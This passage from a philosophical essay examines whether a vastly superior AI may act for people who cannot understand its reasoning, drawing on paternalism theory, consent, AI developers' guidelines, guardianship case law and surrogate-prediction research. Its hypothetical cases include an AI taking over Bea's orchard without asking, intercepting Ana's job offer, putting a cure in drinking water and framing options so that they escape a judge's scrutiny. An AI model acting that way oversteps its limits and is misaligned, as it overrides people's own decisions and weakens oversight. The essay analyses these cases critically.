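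All these people were learning or practising, but one study suggests that experts may lose skills too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

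The comparison was not randomised, and the number of procedures nearly doubled between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended a screening programme. The doctors were therefore busier and may have seen different patients. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which was lower than their earlier rate without it. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain that difference, though it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

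Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the study could have missed a modest change.

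*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but not across a whole society, and that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. It concludes that the evidence so far does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

The experiments are most relevant to how the Decline case might begin, when people stop practising things they could still understand. Designing the AI to give hints or explanations instead of answers can help at that stage. But humans could teach every skill in these studies. A hint helps a student with fractions because she can take the next step herself, and no hint would make that possible with reasoning that humans cannot follow.

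## When helping people who do not understand is paternalism

Suppose an AI takes over Bea's orchard without asking her, and weighs comfort, achievement and self-direction so well that she ends up better off. She may still have a complaint, as the patient in St. Paul had about her left ear. Bea could say the AI treated her paternalistically, because it made her decisions for her own good without her consent.

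### Gerald Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin gives an influential definition in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone acts paternalistically towards a person if they interfere with her liberty or autonomy, by action or omission, without her consent and only because they believe this will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good.

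Acting without someone's consent differs from acting against her will. A person who doesn't know what is happening neither consents nor refuses, so an AI could treat people paternalistically without them ever finding out.

It is harder to say what counts as interference. Force and lies clearly do, and so does withholding information a person has a right to. Gerald Dworkin is less sure about a father who doubts his daughter's financial sense and leaves the money meant for her to another child, to use on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what freedom she has lost. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe also counts manipulation as interference, because it affects how someone decides even if all her options stay open.

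The AI's gift in the Unseen benefit case resembles the father's bequest. It is meant to benefit people who haven't consented to it, but if it changes nothing that they do or could do, it is hard to say what it interferes with. In the Medicine case, whether the AI is being paternalistic depends on how people get the cure. If they ask for it, the AI is not being paternalistic, however little they understand. If the AI puts the cure in the drinking water, it takes away their control over their own bodies, even if everyone who drinks it gets well.

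Much of what the AI does in the Institutions case is for other people's sake, so it is not paternalism. If the AI takes some of Bea's land so that her neighbours can eat, she may complain that this is unjust or that the AI has no authority to do it, but not that it is paternalistic. But a rule is paternalistic if it forbids her to sell the land because she would regret it. Many real rules have both kinds of reason behind them, and Gerald Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" makes his definition too strict. It probably does for an AI that runs a whole society, because such an AI could find some benefit to third parties in almost anything it did.

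He also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with her ends. A *weak* paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A *strong* paternalist might restrain both. Hiding the milk from Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would be weak paternalism, since he wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it.

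### Mill's bridge and Kant's benefactor

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for interfering with him. But he allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him. This does not really infringe the man's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, Mill thought only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

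The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception into the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough, while a hard paternalist sometimes also protects competent adults from fully voluntary choices. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice could fail to be voluntary enough because of coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, strong emotion, bad reasoning or too little thought. He required more voluntariness when the possible harm was larger or harder to reverse.

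Feinberg based this on personal sovereignty, the idea that a person's life belongs to her and that she must decide what to do with it, for better or worse. He thought stopping an involuntary choice did not violate her sovereignty, because the choice was not truly hers. Arneson considers this an exaggeration, since a person can voluntarily act against her settled values.

Feinberg cares about how voluntary the choice is at the time. Arneson gives the example of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret it. For a soft paternalist, their later regret would not justify stopping them now. By the same reasoning, an AI could not justify overruling Bea by correctly predicting that she would thank it in ten years.

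In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that we can do good to other people only according to their idea of happiness, not our own, unless they are young children or insane. He also allowed a benefactor to refuse people things that the benefactor thinks won't make them happy, as long as they have no right to those things. An AI can satisfy Kant's rule in the Medicine case, because almost everyone's idea of happiness includes health, but not in the Unseen benefit case, because nobody's idea of happiness includes the benefit it provides.

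Many of Kant's followers think paternalism is always wrong. They argue that overruling a competent adult treats her merely as a means to her own good. They also forbid force and lies even to stop people from harming others, so they can hardly allow either to stop someone from harming herself. But someone can share their respect for people's decisions and still think a lie is sometimes justified.

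### What is wrong with it

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. For Seana Shiffrin, paternalists substitute their own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is rightly that person's to control, because they think their judgment is better. They need not be acting for that person's good. For Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), paternalists must be trying to benefit the person. He thinks they insult the person by having a low opinion of her ability to manage her own life even when she has the relevant information, which denies her standing as an equal.

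Jason Hanna defends paternalism against this charge in his 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*. According to Cohen's review, Hanna replies that hardly anyone still feels insulted by seat-belt laws. Universities also require adult students to hand in drafts, and pharmacists control access to medicines. These rules imply only that people won't reliably choose prudently, not that they are incapable of planning their lives.

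Shiffrin's objection can hold even when a low opinion of someone's judgment is accurate. If Bea's accountant moved her savings without asking, he would have treated her badly even if she admitted that he knew more about investments. The objection can therefore also apply to a vastly superior AI, although its low opinion of human judgment might be less insulting because it would be accurate and would apply to everyone.

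Daniel Groll objects that a competent adult's will should settle a decision about her own good, rather than being one consideration among others ("Paternalism, Respect, and the Will", 2012). His *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. She wants to see the band Napalm Death tonight. Suppose a friend considers hiding her keys but decides that missing the concert would upset her too much. Fatima gets her way, but only because the friend decided that going was better for her. Similarly, an AI that let Bea run her orchard only because she hated being overruled might never interfere with her, but it would still be treating the decision as its own.

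Others object that paternalism reduces autonomy. If autonomy is simply a good to be maximised, an AI could justify taking away some of Bea's autonomy now to give her more later. Mill argues this way against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Arneson (1980) distinguishes the *freedom* to act on one's desires from *autonomy*, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. An interference can give Bea more options later and still take today's decision away from her.

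These accounts give different results when nobody knew there was a choice. Suppose an AI diverts a hurricane from Ana's town, and nobody learns that a storm was coming. Later it intercepts a job offer meant for Ana because it is sure she would accept and be miserable. Ana hasn't consented to either, but only the job was hers to accept or refuse.

On Shiffrin's account, the AI wronged Ana by putting its judgment in place of hers, even though she had not yet made one. On Quong's account, the AI wronged her by doubting her ability to choose well. She has also lost some autonomy, whether or not she notices. Groll's account is harder to apply because Ana had no specific wish about the job for the AI to override. But she surely wanted people to tell her about job offers, and that general wish might be authoritative too.

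Keeping people uninformed is paternalistic only if the matter was theirs to decide. In the Unseen benefit case, the AI may have wronged nobody if its gift affects nothing they have a right to control. But if the gift changed their bodies, they would have grounds to complain even if they never felt the change.

### When every choice is uninformed

Feinberg's exception for uninformed choices is reasonable when helpers know only a little more than the people they help. Suppose each relevant fact that Bea doesn't know has an independent 1% chance of being one that would change her decision. A human adviser who knows 20 such facts will have grounds to call about 18% of her decisions uninformed. An AI that knows 950 will have grounds to call all but roughly one in 14,000 uninformed. Bea is equally well informed in both cases, but the exception would let the AI overrule almost all her decisions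 because it knows more.

Feinberg's sliding scale makes this worse for important decisions, because they have to be more voluntary to deserve protection from interference. Arneson warned in 1980 that anyone who sets a strict standard of voluntariness confuses voluntary choices with rational ones, and so permits interference whenever someone acts against her own best interests. If people were compared with a sufficiently capable AI, their choices would fail even a fairly relaxed standard, and soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

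Hanna thinks the distinction between soft and hard paternalism is unsound, and that interference is permissible whenever it is in a person's best interest and doesn't wrong anyone else. He could add that constant interference would usually be bad for people. But his view would still allow an AI that judged people's interests perfectly to overrule any decision about their own lives whenever that was better for them on balance, which is what Groll objects to.

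An obvious response is to inform people first. Feinberg would require motorcyclists to take a safety course, then let them decide whether to wear helmets. Hanna replies that the course also interferes with riders. If its benefits justify imposing it against their wishes, some paternalism is acceptable, and if they don't, the course is as wrong as a helmet law. Still, an afternoon's course restricts a rider much less than a lifelong rule. The bigger difficulty with an AI is that Bea might need ten years of lessons before each decision, and no course would be enough if the reasoning is incomprehensible.

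The AI could still tell her what it expects to happen. If she wants to plant cherries, it might say that eight in ten such plantings fail within five years. She knows what a failed orchard is, even if she could never follow the reasoning behind the forecast. However, an AI that selects five facts out of 950 has a lot of influence over her decision, so it would have to choose the facts most useful to her rather than those most likely to change her mind.

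A helper could also interfere only briefly. A soft paternalist may hold the man at the bridge just long enough to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. In Ben-Moshe's example of a longer delay, a riding accident paralyses Mr. R. from the neck down, and a few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is mentally competent, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe thinks there is a case for refusing at first, because Mr. R. may not yet be thinking in terms of his own deepest values. If he still wants to die after discussing it over an extended period, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants.

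Waiting helps Mr. R. because he can use the time to think. If Bea can never grasp what she is missing, she will be just as uninformed when the delay ends, and the AI must then either let her go ahead or stop her permanently. A fixed limit of, say, a week would at least keep the interference temporary.

Ben-Moshe also thinks that imposing a value on someone is harder to justify if she could never come to recognise its authority by deliberating than if she could. A patient who wants to be healthy but will never follow the statistics already values health, so this distinction does not apply to her. It does apply to the Institutions case if the AI imposes, for people's own good, a standard they could never come to accept by thinking about it. The AI has more licence to interfere under Feinberg's exception when people fail to understand, but less under Ben-Moshe's distinction when they could never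 see the point of its values.

Another response is to count a choice as informed if the person knows what a careful human could reasonably find out. The release of a better AI would then not make Bea's decisions less voluntary. But if only an AI can tell that the bridge is about to collapse, it would be absurd to let the man drown because no human engineer could have spotted the crack.

The man at the bridge would turn back at once if someone told him that the bridge was about to fall. He might never understand why it would fall, but he understands falling and already wants to avoid it. That suggests a narrower exception, which lets an AI step in when it is nearly certain of an outcome that the person can understand and already wants to avoid, and there is no time to warn her. This exception is close to what Mill wrote. It does not cover an AI that merely knows more than the person does.

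Bea's choice of cherries would then be her own business. She has heard the forecast and wants cherries anyway, even though she knows the AI has far more information than she does. She is aware that she lacks many of the facts, so she has knowingly taken a risk.

Cohen argues that someone can reasonably want to be free to fail, because she would rather live with the consequences of her own decisions than have others prevent her from making them. She may also deny that a benefit gives other people any reason to interfere if she never agreed to it. Arneson replies that an absolute right against interference is fanaticism, because the good at stake can be enormous and the interference tiny. He contrasts a seat-belt rule with a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice. He seems right, so the right to err probably needs an exception for extreme cases. A better AI would find more of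 those cases, but the size of its advantage over Bea would not by itself be a reason to overrule her.

### How much must a person understand to consent?

Paternalism requires that the person has not consented, so another way to avoid it is to ask for her consent. On the usual view of medical consent, the doctor must explain the treatment, its main risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and the patient must understand the explanation. She doesn't have to understand the biochemistry, or nobody could consent to metformin, whose mechanism is not fully understood. Yet volunteers in clinical trials often misunderstand the risks or don't realise that a treatment is experimental, so on this view many of them have not validly consented.

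The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich think this view wrongly assumes that, to consent, people must understand everything researchers are required to tell them. In their account, a volunteer needs to understand that she is giving permission, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting. Researchers must tell her more than that, because withholding relevant facts would give them improper control over her decision. But if they explain the facts properly and she doesn't understand them all, her consent can still be valid.

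By this standard, people in the Medicine case can easily consent. A sick woman can agree to an injection that may cure her, knowing that nobody can explain how it works. The AI must still tell her what it can about the risks. In the Institutions case, people can agree to a new school or a quicker way of settling disputes, because they know roughly what these are. But if the most important features of the new order involve concepts they lack, they can't identify those features, so their consent doesn't cover them. In the Unseen benefit case, the AI could only ask permission to provide "something good that you cannot conceive of", and that description would fit countless other things equally well.

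One can object that a volunteer who believes an experimental drug is a proven treatment has not really agreed to take part in an experiment. Requiring little understanding for consent also makes people more dependent on the honesty of whoever is asking, which is a serious weakness when they can't check what an AI tells them.

Even a well-informed person has not consented if someone else in effect made the decision. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which is about social robots, describes "hidden influence", where something outside people prompts their behaviour but they think it comes from their own motives. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) adds that someone who has gradually handed her judgment to an AI may be completely satisfied, as were many of the users Sharma and colleagues studied, so her agreement is not evidence of autonomy.

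It proposes looking instead at how she reached the decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. People can often answer these questions without understanding the AI's reasoning. "The AI recommends it" can be a person's own reason if she has good grounds for trusting the AI and could have said no.

### Agreeing in advance

People who can't assess each decision might give an AI general permission beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar arrangement, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Mohr's surgeon might have avoided her lawsuit if she had agreed beforehand that he could treat whichever ear he found to be worse.

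Philosophers disagree about how much control over their own lives people can give up. Feinberg's idea of sovereignty includes the power to bind one's future self, and even to give up sovereignty itself. Mill would not enforce a contract to become a slave. Kant went further in discussing a master who takes away a serf's freedom and looks after him according to the master's own idea of happiness. He thought that this care is not really beneficence, and that a person who willingly accepts the arrangement, counting on the master's kindness, throws away his own humanity.

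General permission works best when its limits are clear to the person who gives it. If Ana tells an AI to cure her illnesses and do nothing else to her body, she will have some idea of when it has gone too far. But if she tells it to do whatever is good for her, her instructions allow anything the AI believes is good for her, and she would have no basis for objecting.

The person being helped also needs to be able to withdraw. An employee can see the pension payments on a payslip and stop them. People in the Institutions case might not know which part of the new order to cancel, or what would happen if they did. They could still have the right to end the whole arrangement, but that right would be worth little if using it made the food supply collapse. The AI could help by keeping a workable alternative in place.

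Past permission is also weaker when the people living under it did not give it, as in a version of the Decline case that takes generations. The AI could ask again every few years, but that would help only if it had not shaped people's wishes so that they would say yes.

### How AI developers and researchers draw the line

Anthropic faces a version of this problem whenever Claude advises someone who knows less than it does. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic introduced it to the public in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions "within their own purview", even if they may harm themselves. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.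 Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

This is close to what Mill recommended for the dangerous bridge. The right to decide does not depend on knowing as much as Claude, so that right does not shrink as Claude improves. But many of the passages on paternalism are about an AI doing too little for people by refusing reasonable requests, lecturing them, or assuming that they can't handle information. In the four cases, the worry is that it may do too much.

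The passages on manipulation and dependence are more relevant to those cases. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling her how it is trying to influence her, or if it expects her to be upset when she finds out. That would rule out hiding Ana's job offer. The test is less useful if the person could not understand the influence even after Claude described it, because she might not know whether to be upset.

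They accept forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. People may also depend on an AI whose claims they can't easily verify, as they do on a good doctor, provided their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. Patients in the Medicine case can meet this condition because they see who gets well, but people in the Institutions case have no such direct check.

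In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI that actively helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They acknowledge that this aim could turn into paternalism, and to prevent that they distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise an AI to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. One person could choose an AI that only follows instructions, and another could choose one that supports her long-term development.

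Their model is a client with a good lawyer or doctor, who benefits from the expert's judgment but keeps the final choice, which they call "scaffolded autonomy". The comparison works well for Bea's cherries, where she can choose the goal and recognise whether she has reached it. It works less well in the Institutions case, where someone who can't judge what the guidance is aiming at has to rely on the AI to tell her whether it is still pursuing the goals she authorised. A client who distrusts her lawyer can get a second opinion from another human, and she usually knows whether she won.

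The way an AI presents its advice can also make it hard to disagree. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's deeper motives from their behaviour, warns that AI often phrases its output authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgments behind it. It suggests letting users edit the system's proposals or supply the first idea themselves. Editing would give Bea some control over a planting plan, but she could correct only the parts she understands.

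The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that a powerful AI may need better ethics than ours to be safe, since people treat one another badly and an AI that copied them would be dangerous. But such an AI might also hold people to its higher standards, and Price and Vold fear "a life in a well-curated moral zoo" whose fences we don't notice. They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies gave up slavery and child labour.

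Stopping people from keeping slaves is not paternalism, because it protects the slaves. Limiting senior doctors' discretion so that an AI can share out treatment more fairly among patients isn't paternalistic either. Price and Vold give this as an example of a change that could come soon. A fence would be paternalistic if it stopped Bea from doing things that harm only herself. But if she can't see the fences, she can't tell whether they protect other people or only her, and she can't object to them in either case.

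## How guardianship law decides for people who cannot

Bea can object to an AI that overrules her because she is a competent adult. Under guardianship law, judges regularly decide for people who are not competent, such as patients in a coma and people with advanced dementia. Someone must first establish that the person cannot make the decision herself. A judge, guardian or carer then decides for her by a legal standard and answers to someone else for the result. If an AI were to act for people who cannot understand it, these rules would be the nearest thing to a tested model.

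### Finding that someone cannot decide

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if she is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, or communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, which may be temporary.

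The test for capacity is easier to pass than it looks. A person understands enough if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and she only needs to remember it for a short time. The assessor starts by presuming that she has capacity and cannot treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks it. Assessors judge capacity separately for each decision. A man with dementia may be unable to weigh up selling his house but able to choose which daughter should help him with his money.

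Patients in the Medicine case would pass because they can understand the likely result and the risks. People in the Institutions case could still make most of their own decisions, but they could not use or weigh the considerations that determine whether the new order is fair.

### Best interests

Anyone who decides for a person without capacity in England must act in her best interests. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives the decision-maker a series of steps rather than a definition of the phrase. He must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and help her take part as fully as she can. He must take account of her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and of the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide. Where practicable, he must also consult her carers and anyone she has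 named. The Act does not rank these considerations.

Most of these decisions never reach a court. If a carer reasonably believes that someone lacks capacity and that he is acting in her best interests, he has the same legal protection as if she had consented, but he is still liable for negligence. He may restrain her only if he reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to that harm.

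Lady Hale explained the standard in the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the first case under the Act to reach that court. David James, a musician, had spent seven months in critical care, dependent on a ventilator. He could not make medical decisions, but he kissed his wife and seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked permission to withhold resuscitation and two other invasive treatments if he got worse. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. One appeal judge thought treatment was futile unless it could cure or relieve the underlying disease. Another thought that if James's wishes were in doubt, the court should assume he would choose as a reasonable person would.

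Hale disagreed with both. She said a treatment can benefit a patient who will never be healthy, and recovery can mean returning to a life that he would consider worthwhile. Decision-makers must consider his welfare "in the widest sense, not just medical but social and psychological", and try to see the treatment from his point of view. But she did not think his wishes must always prevail, since even a fully capable patient cannot always have what he wants. She agreed with the Court of Appeal's result because James had deteriorated badly by the time it heard the case, ten days before he died.

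The best-interests standard therefore draws on several theories of well-being without choosing among them. James's enjoyment of his family would matter to a hedonist, and his determination to survive would matter on the preference-satisfaction view. A judge has to weigh such considerations together without a formula.

That leaves judges free to overrule strong wishes. 39 Essex Chambers' *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust v EF & Ors* (2025) summarises a December 2025 decision about EF, a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome and kidney failure. He needed dialysis three times a week but had missed many sessions and left others early, which put him at risk of sudden death. He did not want to have dialysis in hospital or leave his father, who insisted that nothing was wrong with EF's kidneys. Mr Justice McKendrick accepted that the father had given EF a home and a social life, and that a court would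 probably not have separated them if EF's kidneys had been healthy. But he concluded that the quality and length of EF's life weighed strongly in favour of moving him to supported living. The Official Solicitor, who represented EF in court, had also argued for the move despite EF's opposition.

EF could not understand why he needed dialysis, but he may be able to tell whether he feels better with it. His case resembles the Medicine case, except that the treatment came with a large loss. He no longer lives with his father, and he certainly understands that.

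Past beliefs can also count for more than anything the patient is likely to feel. The Court of Protection's *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (2025) concerned a 60-year-old man who had suffered a severe brain haemorrhage. His doctors thought he was in a vegetative state, and the hospital wanted to stop tube-feeding him. His consultant believed that years of total dependence, with no positive experiences, might be intolerable for such an independent man. His two partners replied that he believed in healing and never gave up. One accepted that she had never discussed with him what he would want in this condition. Both also believed he was sending them messages through a medium.

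Mrs Justice Theis decided that feeding should continue, largely because of the patient's past spiritual beliefs, according to the case summary *Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD*. If the doctors were right about his prospects, a hedonist could see no benefit to him in staying alive. The judge could give his beliefs weight without sharing them, but she needed evidence of what they were. He had lived long enough as a competent adult to leave some.

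### Who decides what is on offer

A court acting for a patient has no more power than the patient would have had. James could have refused a treatment but could not have ordered his doctors to provide one, so the court could not either. So it matters a great deal who decides which treatments are available.

*Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, concerned Robert Barnor, whom strokes had left with irreversible brain damage. His doctors decided to stop dialysis, but his family thought he was improving. A specialist advising the hospital had told the doctors to be clear about what kind of decision they were making. She advised that a dispute over whether dialysis was in his best interests belonged in the Court of Protection, but that the court could not make them provide dialysis if they were declining to offer it because it was clinically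 inappropriate. A judge refused Barnor's daughter permission to bring her case, and the Court of Appeal then granted it. Barnor died on the morning of the next hearing.

An AI could unintentionally escape scrutiny in a similar way. If it both designs the options and recommends one, a judge who can only approve or reject its proposals has little control over which options it left out. In the Institutions case, the best alternative to the new order might be one that only the AI could have thought of.

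### Choosing for a man who had never chosen

Some American courts use a different standard, *substituted judgment*, under which the decision-maker tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. This is easiest to apply to someone who used to be competent, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied it in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) to a man who had never been competent.

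Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a mental age of less than three, and communicated by gestures and grunts. He had lived in state institutions since 1923. In April 1976 doctors found that he had a fatal leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, but it was certain to make him suffer. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain. Most competent patients choose chemotherapy in this situation. The trial judge nevertheless ordered doctors not to give it to him. The higher court agreed, and he died that September.

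The court thought other patients' usual preference for chemotherapy was weak evidence of what Saikewicz would want, because those patients knew why they were suffering. The guardian appointed to represent him had pointed out that he would be in pain "the reason for which he will never understand". A fairer comparison would be with people told only that something unfamiliar would hurt them, that they might be tied down in a strange place, and that the advantages involved ideas of time and death that they could not grasp.

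Under the court's test, the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent but took into account his present and future incompetence.

It is hard to say who this imagined person is. If Saikewicz had been competent all his life, he would have understood the treatment, so the main argument against it would have disappeared and he might well have chosen it. But he would also have had a completely different life. As he actually was, he could not choose at all. The court imagines a competent man deciding for his own incompetent self. That man needs a view about how much pain a few more months of life are worth. Saikewicz never had one, so the judge has to supply it or borrow it from other people.

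New York's highest court refused to follow this reasoning in *Matter of Storar* (1981), which concerned a man with terminal cancer and a mental age of about eighteen months. The court agreed with one witness that asking what he would want if he were competent was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

The formula closely resembles Railton's, which works for Lonnie because his informed counterpart can reason from Lonnie's own tastes and aims. The court knew that Saikewicz feared strange surroundings and depended on routine, but it did not know of any larger aims. Those facts were enough to decide the case. Chemotherapy would have been worse for him than for most people because he could not understand it, and a judge could have reached that conclusion by considering his best interests directly.

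The court also argued from equality. If competent patients may refuse a painful treatment with a small chance of success, it would be degrading to force that treatment on every patient who cannot refuse. That is a good argument for allowing someone to refuse on Saikewicz's behalf, whether or not he would have refused himself.

His case is also relevant to the Institutions case, because an upheaval that people could bear if they understood its purpose may be much harder on people who never will. An AI working out whether a reform benefits Ana should therefore count her bewilderment as a harm, even if she would have no reason for it if she understood the reform.

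### Will and preferences

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges the whole procedure. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. *General Comment No. 1* (2014), from the committee that monitors the convention, distinguishes legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that count in law, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. The committee argued that a lack of skill never justifies taking away someone's legal standing. It objected to tests like the English one because assessors apply them in ways that discriminate against disabled people, and presume they can accurately measure what goes on inside someone's mind.

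The committee wants governments to abolish "substitute decision-making", by which it means guardianship in general, including decisions based on best interests. The term is therefore much broader than substituted judgment. The committee recommends replacing it with *supported decision-making*, in which the disabled person makes the decision herself and people she trusts explain her options, help her think them through and make sure that others understand her answer. If nobody can find out what she wants after serious efforts, the people around her should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. The committee thinks this standard should replace best interests altogether for adults.

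Some legislatures have moved in this direction. In British Columbia, an adult who could not make an ordinary contract may still appoint a representative. Whether she can do so depends on factors such as whether she can show approval and disapproval, and whether she has a trusting relationship with the person she has chosen. Ireland began replacing its wardship system in 2023. An adult there can now choose someone to assist her or to make decisions jointly with her. If neither would be enough, a court can still appoint a representative to decide for her.

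In those cases, the person leaves no will to interpret. Saikewicz at least had likes and dislikes that his carers could observe, but someone who has been unconscious since birth has never expressed any. Calling a decision for her the best interpretation of her will would only disguise the interpreter's own view of what is good for her. In an English case described in Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection case update April 2026* (2026), Mr Justice Poole could not ascertain what a woman named Ruby felt about an application to appoint a welfare deputy, a person with continuing authority over decisions about her care. He had "no doubt", however, that Ms Parr, who already acted for her, was "highly attuned" to her needs. That skill can guide decisions even when there is no will to interpret.

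A person's will and her preferences may also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes using "will" for her deeper, more lasting commitments and "preferences" for her present inclinations. When the two conflict, he would usually give priority to the will. On that reading, EF's dialysis could be justified if he had a lasting commitment to staying alive and well. If he simply wanted to stay with his father and avoid hospitals, the committee's standard would count against moving him.

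Supported decision-making is an attractive model for AI because it leaves the decision with the person. An AI could explain a contract to Bea and let her decide whether to sign. But this requires an explanation the person can understand, and in the Institutions case none exists for the features that matter most. The AI could still explain the other features and forecast how Ana's life would change. It would have to interpret her will on the features it couldn't explain, and it is unclear how well anyone can do that.

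### Guessing what someone wants

Researchers test relatives by asking a patient who is still competent what she would choose in imaginary medical situations, and asking a relative to predict her answers. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, with about 2,600 pairs of patients and surrogates and more than 19,500 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them.

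Random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so 68% is not impressive. The following year the same researchers proposed a simple rule based on what most people want: give life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that the patient will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. They found that this rule could predict patients' choices about as well as relatives do. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical tool that would improve on such rules by also using facts about the patient, such as age and sex.

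Overall accuracy may not show which patients a method gets wrong. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal would be right about the 80 who would refuse but wrong about all 20 who want treatment. Relatives who are right 68% of the time in both groups would be right about only 68 patients, but these would include roughly 14 of the 20 who want treatment. If the treatment would save lives, those 14 have good reason to prefer their relatives to the rule.

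Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues try to avoid this problem in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They propose training a language model on a person's own writing and other records of her choices, so that it predicts from her values and not just from those of people like her. They call this a kind of "digital psychological twin". It might detect a pattern across thousands of messages that her daughter had forgotten or never seen, but it might also learn from messages she wrote while depressed or showing off to friends.

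Early tests give little evidence of whether this would work for real patients. Nolan and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions*, invented 50 incapacitated patients and gave language models descriptions of their values. Three experts rated the models' recommendations at 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The models did best when the values were written as short free-text accounts. Because the patients were fictional, nobody could check the recommendations against what they would have chosen.

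Even perfect predictions of a patient's wishes would not settle who should decide. Groll's Fatima could complain that her friend treated the decision as his own, even though he predicted her wishes correctly. Many patients also want their families involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and worry about burdening them. A tool could advise the family and leave the decision to them, though tired and frightened relatives may find it hard to disagree with a prediction presented as more accurate than their own.

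Every study of accuracy compares a prediction with the answer of someone who understands the question, so these studies cannot test predictions for people who could never have understood it. Saikewicz could never have given such an answer. People in the Institutions case could not say whether they prefer the new order's principle of fairness to another they are equally unable to grasp. A model trained on everything Ana ever wrote could still give a confident answer on her behalf, but there would be nothing to compare it with. The model could, however, reasonably predict how she would react to losing her garden.

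### Supervising the guardian

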